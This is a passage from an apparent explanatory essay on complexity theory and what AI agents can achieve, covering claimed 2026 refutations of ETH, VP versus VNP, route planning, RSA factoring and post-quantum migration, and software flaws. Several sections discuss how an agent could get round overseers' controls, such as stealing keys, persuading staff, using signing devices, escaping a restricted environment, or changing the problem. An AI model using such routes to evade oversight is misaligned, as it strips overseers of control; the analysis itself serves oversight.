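Subexponential running times can still be hopeless in practice. The table compares four running times at n = 10,000 variables, for a computer that takes a billion steps a second. The last row is hypothetical, since nobody claims to have an algorithm that fast.

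| Number of steps | At n = 10,000 | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (brute force) | 2^10,000 | about 10^2,994 |
| The announced bound, if its hidden constant were 1 | about 2^7,316 | about 10^2,186 |
| 1.307ⁿ (best earlier methods) | about 2^3,863 | about 10^1,146 |
| 2^√n (illustration) | 2^100 | about 40 trillion |

Even with a hidden constant of 1, the announced bound is far worse at this size than those of earlier methods. It drops below 1.307ⁿ only at about 10⁷⁹ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

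The real constants are much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 2, the general bound would beat brute force only above about 10³² variables, and with a constant of 3, only above about 10¹²⁶. They then trace the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The running time that the proof guarantees stays above 2ⁿ until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for any computer to write down.

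Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that it beats the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only beyond 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. His improvements reduce this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). He also argues that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could beat those methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. His paper is an unreviewed preprint that he wrote with Claude models, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They are similar in scale to what Dias and Lima found for OpenAI's algorithm, though, and even an error of many orders of magnitude wouldn't make either algorithm usable.

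A quite different algorithm might still be practical. Williams told AFP that the result opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences.

### The hardness that remains

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It is the conjecture that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in O(2^{L^{1−ε}}) time. An algorithm that took 2^√L steps would contradict it, but the new algorithms don't, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of L.

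Many of the limits that follow from ETH also hold, with small changes, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For finding the shortest tour of n points in a plane, ETH rules out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^{1/2−ε} or less, for every ε > 0, which would make little difference to an agent planning routes.

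*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation would give subexponential algorithms for some standard graph problems, such as finding a large set of people who are all strangers to one another. But it may not help when the solution has to be connected. The natural way to express this requirement as a SAT formula uses about n log n variables, and with that many the new bound is no longer subexponential in n.

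So the worst cases of 3-SAT are, for now, about as hard for an agent to solve as they were before October, but the conjectures behind such limits now warrant a different level of confidence. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is easier to believe than ETH because it is a weaker claim, but nobody has proved it either.

### VP and VNP

The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 23 November concern a different kind of hardness. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* introduces them with the determinant of a two-by-two matrix, ad − bc. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each expression has more than six billion terms. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant without writing out the terms, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for the permanent.

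In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, differ. VP is the class of polynomials that can be computed by arithmetic circuits whose size grows only polynomially. These circuits can only add and multiply. VNP contains all of VP, and the permanent belongs to it. The claimed result is that the two classes do differ, and that no circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic's paper makes the same claim for a polynomial that represents round trips through a set of cities. Each direct connection between two cities has its own symbol, each possible tour is the product of its connections' symbols, and the polynomial is the sum of those products.

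Anthropic's paper comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. The company's own documentation adds, "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

Even if the proof is right, P versus NP remains open, because an agent looking for one tour doesn't need the polynomial, which encodes every tour. The permanent shows how different these tasks can be. For a table with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. No fast method is known for computing it, but operations researchers have had fast methods for finding one such assignment since the 1950s. An ordinary program can also compare numbers and choose what to do next, which an arithmetic circuit can't.

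### A route through 24,978 places in Sweden

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Deciding whether there is a round trip within a given length is NP-complete. For 24,978 places in Sweden, the number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of these places with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528. On 20 May 2004 the lower bound reached 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's tour was optimal. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

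Proving a lower bound on the length of every tour doesn't require listing the tours. For example, if four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4, the diagonals are 5. The two shortest roads at each city have lengths 3 and 4, so the two roads that a tour uses there total at least 7. Adding these totals for the four cities gives at least 28, but this counts each road in the tour twice, once at each end. So every tour has length at least 14. The perimeter is a tour of length 14, so it must be the shortest.

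For most maps, this simple bound is well below the length of the best tour. Researchers then use linear programming to get a stronger bound, and they divide the possible tours into groups and bound each group separately. This can take a very long time, as it did for Sweden.

But an agent with deliveries to make in Sweden could have used the route in March 2003. By June it would have known that waiting for a shorter route could save at most 69 units, or 0.008% of the distance. The rest of the computation proved that the route was already the shortest possible.

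Suppose the agent's goals are to complete the tour within various distance limits. Helsgaun's route meets any limit of 855,597 or more, and no tour meets a limit below 855,528. In June 2003 only the limits from 855,528 to 855,596 were in doubt, and it later turned out that no tour meets those either. So from 18 March onward, the agent's effective power over these goals equalled its power in principle, though nobody could prove this for another fourteen months.

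An almost-shortest tour still gets the packages delivered, whereas the cell door in the previous section stays shut even when 39 of its 40 switches are right.

### Does complexity theory cap what AI can do?

Some writers have argued that computational complexity will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. The technologist Ramez Naam compared designing a more intelligent mind to simulating molecules, where the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the problem. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

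The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could at least copy itself, which would give 100%. He thinks Naam's model makes more sense if each additional unit of intelligence takes more computation than the last. In that case progress slows if the amount of computation is fixed, but it needn't stop if that amount grows.

Gwern also writes out the general argument as a series of steps, nearly all of which he disputes. According to the argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Its rewards are therefore only slightly greater, and the long-term consequences are small.

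A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances, and some of Gwern's examples are very large. Researchers have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. One planning program translated a satellite-scheduling problem into a SAT formula with nearly 20 million variables, which would be hopeless to solve in the worst case, and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

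These examples are successes that people chose to report, so they don't show what share of practical problems is easy. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable are a standard source of instances that are hard for solvers, even at sizes far below 20 million variables. An opponent can also choose hard instances, as designers of encryption try to do. Gwern's objection therefore works well for scheduling and logistics, where nobody is trying to make the problem hard, and much less well against an adversary.

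**Approximate answers.** By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed that, for points in a plane and any fixed percentage, a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tour within that percentage of the shortest.

This guarantee depends on the geometry. Suppose the distances can be any numbers, and take a map of n cities where only some pairs have a road between them. Assign length 1 to each pair with a road and length 1,001n to each pair without one. If there is a round trip that visits each city once using only roads, its length is n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would then have to return a tour of length at most 1,000n, which can't include any pair without a road. So the algorithm would find a round trip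 by road whenever there is one, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The same argument works for any constant in place of 1,000, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a constant factor of the shortest for arbitrary distances.

The approximate version of 3-SAT is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If every clause has three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because each clause is false with probability 1/8. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause. Brunner and colleagues derive a stronger limit from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, then for some fixed fraction below 1, no algorithm running in O(2^{m^{1−ε}}) time, for any ε > 0, can distinguish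 fully satisfiable formulas with m clauses from those where at most that fraction of clauses can be satisfied. Settling for an approximation better than that fraction would therefore save very little time in the worst case.

Finding a large group of mutual friends is even harder to do approximately. Suppose a network of n people contains a group of k who are all friends, and the agent will settle for any k people with many friendships among them. Under the same hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a group whose number of friendships is within a factor of 2^{(log n)^{1−ε}} of the maximum. This factor eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n.

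These results also concern worst cases and depend on conjectures. Still, they show that the claim "an approximate answer will do" needs a separate argument for each problem. In some tasks an approximate answer has no value. For example, a proof with one false step may prove nothing.

An agent can often reach its goal by changing the problem to an easier one. Gwern's examples include warehouses with lines or barcodes on the floor, which let robots always determine their location without good vision. A delivery company that can't find a route within its time limit might rent a second truck. This matters for oversight because people who estimate what an agent can do from the difficulty of its assigned problem will miss these workarounds. Changing the problem helps less when the goal is to solve the hard problem itself, since an agent trying to prove a particular theorem can't substitute an easier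 one.

Gwern argues that a powerful agent can acquire thousands or millions of times more computing power. How much this helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For a task that takes n² steps, a million times more computation allows inputs 1,000 times longer. For brute-force search over n variables, it allows 20 more variables, because 2²⁰ is about a million. With an algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps, it allows about 52 more. The argument for a cap is strongest here, because an agent that has nothing better than exponential search makes very little progress by buying more computers.

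A better algorithm helps much more. In 2⁶⁰ steps, brute force can handle 60 variables, while a method that takes 1.307ⁿ steps can handle about 155. Two agents with similar hardware can therefore differ considerably in what they can solve, even when both need exponential time.

**Small advantages compound.** Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This calculation ignores draws, which also count toward the expected score, but an advantage in each game does grow over a match. Similarly, an agent that gets each step of a task right with probability 99% completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time.

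An advantage in search doesn't always compound, because ordinary methods sometimes leave little or nothing to improve. Gwern suggests that a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would gain a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in shipping are only a few percent. That may be true where such inefficiency remains. On the Swedish tour, a competitor with unlimited computation would have saved nothing, because Helsgaun's route was already the shortest possible.

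Gwern is right that the argument for a general cap fails, since it needs every step to hold and several are weak. He says any one of his objections would be enough to refute it. But refuting the argument doesn't show that AI systems will be powerful, and some narrower limits remain. If an agent must solve the hard instances of a particular problem exactly, and has no way around them, it may be almost unable to achieve that goal, however capable it is otherwise.

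We also can't use these limits to predict which of two agents will win a contest. Chess and Go, generalized to boards of any size, are extremely hard in the worst case, yet programs beat the best human players because they only have to play better than their opponents. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson as saying that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect methods than ours.

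### What a proof of P = NP would give an agent

A proof of P = NP might not give an agent a usable algorithm. Donald Knuth has long argued that P may equal NP but that a proof might be of little use. Analysts at the brokerage K33 cite him in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), adding that a proof might not show how to build the algorithm. Even an explicit algorithm could be too slow. One that took n¹⁰ steps would need 10⁴⁰ steps at n = 10,000, about eight billion times as many as the 2^√n in the table above.

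If 3-SAT had a fast algorithm, an agent could use it on any search problem with a fast check. To find the shortest tour of Sweden, it would test whether a tour exists within a given length, adjust that limit until it found the smallest one that works, and then recover the tour. This would also show that no shorter tour exists, so the 85 processor-years of proof would be unnecessary. The agent could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, and break the encryption that protects most communications.

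If P = NP, the agent could also plan against opponents in some cases. Whether some plan works whatever the opponent replies isn't obviously an NP question, but P = NP would put it in P as long as the number of rounds is fixed, the moves are short enough, and checking who won is quick enough. P = NP isn't known to be enough when the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, or when a planning problem's shortest solutions are exponentially long.

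Information about the world is something else the algorithm couldn't supply. The prisoner choosing between two unmarked doors would still have to guess.

The algorithm would also return whatever passes the test, including a route over a closed bridge if the software's map doesn't show the closure. Overseers could use the same algorithm to find any flaw with a short demonstration that a fast check can recognise, but they would still have to specify what counts as a flaw.

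## Encryption: a gap between finding and checking made on purpose

A cipher needs a problem that the intended reader can solve and an eavesdropper can't. Since the 1970s, designers have taken many such problems from arithmetic, such as finding the prime factors of a number. For example, the product of the primes 83 and 97 is 8,051. Someone who sees only 8,051 can look for a factor by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The 23rd prime, 83, is the first that works. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication.

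### How fast the cost of factoring grows

Trying primes in turn soon becomes hopeless. A standard key today contains a number of 617 digits, the product of two primes of about 309 digits each, so there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes to try. The best published method for such numbers, the general number field sieve, does much better. Its running time is roughly L_N[1/3, 1.92], where

L_N[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1−a)).

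With a = 0 this is a power of ln N, which is polynomial in the number of digits of N. With a = 1 it is a power of N, which is exponential in the number of digits, and the sieve's running time is between the two.

Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes how Eric Lu of Cognition used the sieve to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, on 3 September 2026. The work was spread over many graphics processors (GPUs). It took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one GPU and cost an estimated $414,000. The table uses the formula to scale up Lu's figure.

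| Length of N | Decimal digits | Single-digit multiplications to check the factors | Work to find the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 862 bits (RSA-260) | 260 | 16,900 | 13 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | 309 | about 24,000 | about 1,000 GPU-years |
| 2,048 bits | 617 | about 95,000 | about a trillion GPU-years |
| 4,096 bits | 1,234 | about 381,000 | about 10²⁴ GPU-years |

The last three estimates ignore smaller terms in the formula, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful. AI coding agents helped Lu reduce the computation needed for the longest stage about tenfold, without a new algorithm. At this size, a tenfold reduction across all stages would make it possible to factor a number about 25 digits longer with the same amount of computation. Also in September, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026), Steve Weis of Anthropic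 used Claude to factor a 270-digit number.

All of this is about the best method that anyone has published. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow.

### A toy RSA key

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman presented the RSA cipher in 1977. Suppose the owner of a key picks the primes 5 and 11. The public key is their product, 55, together with an exponent, 3. To send the number 9, a sender computes 9³ = 729, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 14. The owner raises 14 to the 7th power, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 9.

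This works because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20, a multiple of both 5 − 1 and 11 − 1. Raising any number to such a power doesn't change its remainder when divided by 55. The owner calculated the secret exponent 7 from the primes 5 and 11, and anyone else who can factor 55 can do the same.

The owner can also use the secret key to sign a message. To sign the message 9, the owner raises it to the secret exponent, 7, and divides by 55. The remainder, 4, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key, since 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. Producing a valid signature is a search problem whose solution is very easy to check, and the secret exponent makes the search easy for the owner alone.

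Real systems mix random data into a message before encrypting it. Without that step, an eavesdropper who knew the message was either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both with the public key and see which result matched the intercepted ciphertext.

The owner also needs large primes, and fast tests can tell whether a number is prime without finding its factors. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For 55 the remainder is 49, so 55 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 5 and 11. Factoring seems to differ from SAT in this respect. A fast way to tell whether a SAT problem has a solution could be used to find one quickly, but finding a number's factors still seems to be hard even when a fast test shows that they exist.

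### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate for what cryptographers call a one-way function. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it but no such algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can usefully reverse it. More exactly, for every such algorithm A and every fixed k,

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/nᵏ

once n is large enough, where x is a random input of n bits. The algorithm doesn't have to recover x itself. Any input that produces the same output counts as a success.

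The probability is over random inputs, so this is a strict form of average-case hardness. A method that broke one key in a thousand would fail on nearly every key, but it would still expose about a thousand customers of a bank that had a million. P ≠ NP would not guarantee hardness this strong, because it concerns only worst cases.

The difficulty of factoring a number depends a lot on how the number is chosen. About 77% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so you can usually find a factor of a randomly picked number immediately. RSA keys are harder to factor because their owners deliberately make them by multiplying two large primes.

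Even if P ≠ NP, factoring might be easy in the worst case. Take the yes-or-no question "Does N have a prime factor below k?" The full list of N's prime factors is a short certificate for either answer. If this problem were NP-complete, every problem in NP would also have short certificates for "no", which most specialists doubt. So factoring is probably not NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for it could exist without making every problem in NP easy.

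Cryptographers can sometimes show that typical cases are as hard as the worst ones. Suppose somebody had a method that decrypted 1% of random messages under one RSA key. To decrypt 14 in the toy example, they could multiply it by 2³ to get 112, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If the method can decrypt 2, the answer is 18, and halving that gives the original message, 9. If it can't, they can try again with the cube of another number instead of 2³. So all messages under a single key are about equally hard to decrypt, but this doesn't show whether some keys are harder to break than others. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that random instances of some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are at least as hard as the worst instances of related problems. This is part of the appeal of lattice-based ciphers.

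### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities that complexity theorists had not ruled out into five "worlds". He illustrated them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy is supposed to have added the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. In Impagliazzo's version, the humiliated teacher wants to set problems that Gauss can't solve.

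| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but typical instances of NP problems are easy | Find hard problems, but only by spending about as long as Gauss needs to solve them |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical instances, but there are no one-way functions | Set problems that Gauss can't solve, without knowing the answers either |
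| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set hard problems with the answers already in hand |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss hears every word |

Public-key encryption requires one-way functions, which require problems that are hard on typical instances, which in turn require P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse of any of these implications. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore rule out only Algorithmica, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if it stands, rules out none of the five worlds.

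In Pessiland, hard problems are common, but ciphers can't use them because nobody can make a hard problem together with its solution. In Minicrypt, public-key encryption is impossible, but people who already share a key can encrypt messages to each other, and digital signatures work. Losing RSA wouldn't by itself put us in Minicrypt, since public-key encryption could rest on some other problem.

Impagliazzo defined the five worlds by polynomial time, which can still be impractically long, so RSA could remain secure in practice even in Algorithmica. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) calculates that a factoring algorithm taking n¹⁰ steps on an n-bit number would need about 41 million years for a 2,048-bit key, even at a billion billion steps a second.

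### What a secret key does to power

The owner of an RSA key and an eavesdropper can both type any 309-digit number into a computer. To read the owner's messages, the best available plan for either of them is to type in one of the key's two primes and then decrypt. Their power in principle is therefore equal, but the owner's effective power is close to 1 and the eavesdropper's is close to 0, because only the owner knows a prime to type in, which takes just 128 bytes to store.

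The public key determines the primes, so the eavesdropper lacks only the computation needed to find them. With some other ciphers, the eavesdropper lacks the information itself. Suppose two people share a random secret digit, 9, and one wants to send the digit 4. The sender adds them, gets 13, and transmits only the last digit, 3. A listener who doesn't know the secret learns nothing about the message, because a 3 is equally compatible with every digit from 0 to 9. If the secret is as long as the message and is never reused, no amount of computation helps, so this cipher is safe even in Algorithmica. But its users have to share the whole secret in advance.

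Overseers can use the same gap to limit an AI agent. For example, a payment system might act only on instructions signed with a key that the agent doesn't hold. Even a very weak computer can check a signature, but to forge one the agent would have to break the signature scheme, which takes more than being cleverer than its overseers.

A fast factoring algorithm would break every RSA key, whereas a stolen key compromises only its owner, who can replace it. Nobody could take the algorithm back once it had spread. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal code-breaking algorithms from the AI companies that discover them.

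### What companies and governments announced in late 2026

Specialists were already sharing rumours of such an algorithm in November. On the 24th, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic could factor in polynomial time. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. ENTER.CO's *La "bomba" de la IA que podría romper el cifrado de internet* reports that he is virtually certain the companies have one or more "bombs", but much less sure what they are. Neither company had announced a factoring algorithm by 28 November, and Infobae still treated the story as a rumour on 3 December.

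On 25 November, Google published a 54-page paper by Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on its Gemini 4 model. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the paper claims to prove a better bound on the expected time for factoring. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a bound of L_N[1/2, 1] in 1992, and the claimed bound is L_N[1/3, 105]. The number field sieve already seems to achieve the 1/3 in practice, but its analysis depends on unproved assumptions.

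The constant 105 makes the guarantee useless for breaking codes. For a 2,048-bit key, ignoring smaller terms, the 1992 formula gives about 10⁴⁴ steps and the new one about 10¹⁹²¹, far more than trying every possible divisor would take. The new formula gives the smaller figure only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits. The algorithm may run faster than its guarantee, but Google hasn't claimed a practical break of RSA. Google had not yet released the Lean files when it published the paper, and Леви noted in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* at the start of December that there had been no independent check.

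The four papers Anthropic released on 30 November concern the ciphers meant to replace RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by factoring large numbers quickly, so the US standards institute NIST has approved replacements based on lattices, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use.

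The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the work. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). The panel expects improvements to the attack. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has less long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, which both standards use, than in lattices without it.

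On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three agencies confirm that American AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They judge that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Read strictly, this does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some way off.

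The same day, NSA issued a separate advisory recommending that owners of national security systems immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two documents address different questions, because adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later.

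Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a joint statement supporting the government's guidance. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes them as saying they are working to help organisations make the change "across the Internet".

The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. They may have meant the lattice results, since lattice ciphers are already in use. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts post-quantum encryption at over 35% of Cloudflare's non-automated web traffic. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and couldn't yet give all the details, which suggests an unpublished result. The advice to move faster doesn't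 show which result the agencies meant. After reading the lattice papers, the review group also recommended continuing the move, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems.

An attacker who has stored encrypted traffic can test guesses against it privately, as often as they like. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for the deadline this creates for switching to a new cipher. Some secrets will leak if x + y > z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch takes, and z is how many years away a practical attack is. If medical records must stay private for 25 years and the hospital needs five years to switch, the records are safe only if no attack arrives within 30 years.

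Signatures are usually less urgent, because a forgery is useful only while somebody still accepts the old key. The US government's timetable reflects this. The White House told agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. For the most important systems, MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives deadlines of the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures.

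### Ways round the cipher

An agent can read an encrypted message without breaking the cipher. It can steal the key, read the message on a device that has already decrypted it, or persuade someone with access to hand over the message. If the agent has permission to use a device that signs instructions, it can also get valid signatures without seeing the key.

Attackers can also exploit faulty implementations. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the secure web servers they scanned, because some devices had chosen their primes with too little randomness. The mathematics of RSA was sound, but those keys didn't come from the distribution that its security depends on. A specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when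 it is bad.

Even an attack on the mathematics may not require solving the hard problem that the encryption is supposed to depend on. Nobody has proved that forging an RSA signature is as hard as factoring the key. Google DeepMind's agents found a way to forge certain signatures under retired 1,024-bit keys with less than a thousandth of the computation that factoring would take, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026).

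Suppose 500 employees can each open a company's files, and a convincing message has a 1% chance of tricking any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is tricked is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Moving from 2,048-bit to 4,096-bit keys would make factoring about a trillion times harder but would not change that chance. Overseers who want to know whether an agent can get into the files have to estimate how hard the easiest route is, and key length affects only the difficulty of factoring.

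## Software flaws: easy to demonstrate, hard to rule out

Mistakes in software give an agent another way to get around a cipher. Security specialists call a mistake a vulnerability if it lets somebody do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading files without permission. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while the owner wants to know that there are none. The claim that a system has no vulnerabilities is therefore of the "no plan works" kind, as is the claim that an AI agent can't get out of the restricted environment where its overseers run it.

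### One failing input and every possible input

Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, a and b, by adding them and halving the sum. In Java, an ordinary whole number can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both 1.5 billion, their sum is too large, so the computer stores −1,294,967,296 instead and the program returns −647,483,648. This pair of numbers is a certificate that the program has a flaw, because anyone can run the program on it and see the wrong answer.

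Joshua Bloch, then a software engineer at Google, reported in 2006 that this mistake had been in Java's standard search routine for about nine years. Programmers had tested the routine, but on lists too short to trigger the error.

More tests would have found this flaw, but no practical number of tests could show that the program has no flaws. Trying all of the roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of non-negative numbers of this size would take 146 years at a billion pairs a second. Random tests support a weaker claim. If 3,000 random inputs all work, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 fails. That may be enough to guard against accidental failures, but attackers don't pick their inputs at random.

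A better program computes a + (b − a)/2. If 0 ≤ a ≤ b and both numbers fit in the integer type, then b − a fits too, and the result is never more than b. This argument covers every such pair. Formal verification uses proofs like this one, usually checked by computer, to show that a program meets a specification.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. If a is −2 billion and b is 2 billion, b − a is 4 billion, which is too large. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* had a proof that a similar search routine was correct, but the proof left out the limit on the size of numbers, and the routine had the same flaw as Java's. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that, for proofs about AI systems, someone still has to show that the model of the world used in the proof matches the real one.

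Formal verification can also take much more work than writing the software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), met its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines, about 4,600 times as many. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the work per line has probably fallen, but writing a full specification of Linux would itself be a huge task.

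### What a cheap check does for an agent

An agent with its own copy of a program can test it privately, running thousands of attempts at once and keeping only the inputs that make the program fail. This makes the agent more capable in practice, even if nearly every attempt finds nothing.

Security researchers used this method long before language models. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on them. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. This partial feedback helps for the same reason that testing one switch at a time helped the prisoner at the cell door.

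Successful attempts can also improve later ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a check scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that how easy it is to train AI to solve a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

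Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training. Finding software flaws meets them better than repairing flaws does.

| Wei's condition | Finding a flaw | Repairing a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Usually, if the program visibly fails | Less often, since maintainers may want a different repair |
| Checking takes seconds | Often, once the software is ready to run | Running tests may, but careful review doesn't |
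| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Tests can, but reviewers have limited time |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly | Less well, since a bad repair can pass the tests |
| It's easy to rank solutions | Partly, for example by how much code an input reaches | Partly, by how many tests pass |

Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it's good for people would take years. Sometimes work done beforehand makes checking easier. For example, a good set of tests lets a computer check thousands of solutions to a coding problem without anyone reading them.

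His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks that don't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. So most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if AI were equally good at tasks that are hard to verify.

Wei's claim also depends on what "solvable" means. If it means only that a solution exists, the claim is false, because the prisoner's 80-switch door has a solution that anyone can check in seconds, but no amount of training would help an agent guess a random code. If it means that an agent could find the solution with a realistic amount of computation, the claim is plausible but much less surprising. Wei's fifth condition rules out the door, because all wrong codes look equally bad. For pass-or-fail tasks, he suggests getting around this by averaging results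 over many examples, but that works only if the model solves some of them.

### DARPA's competition

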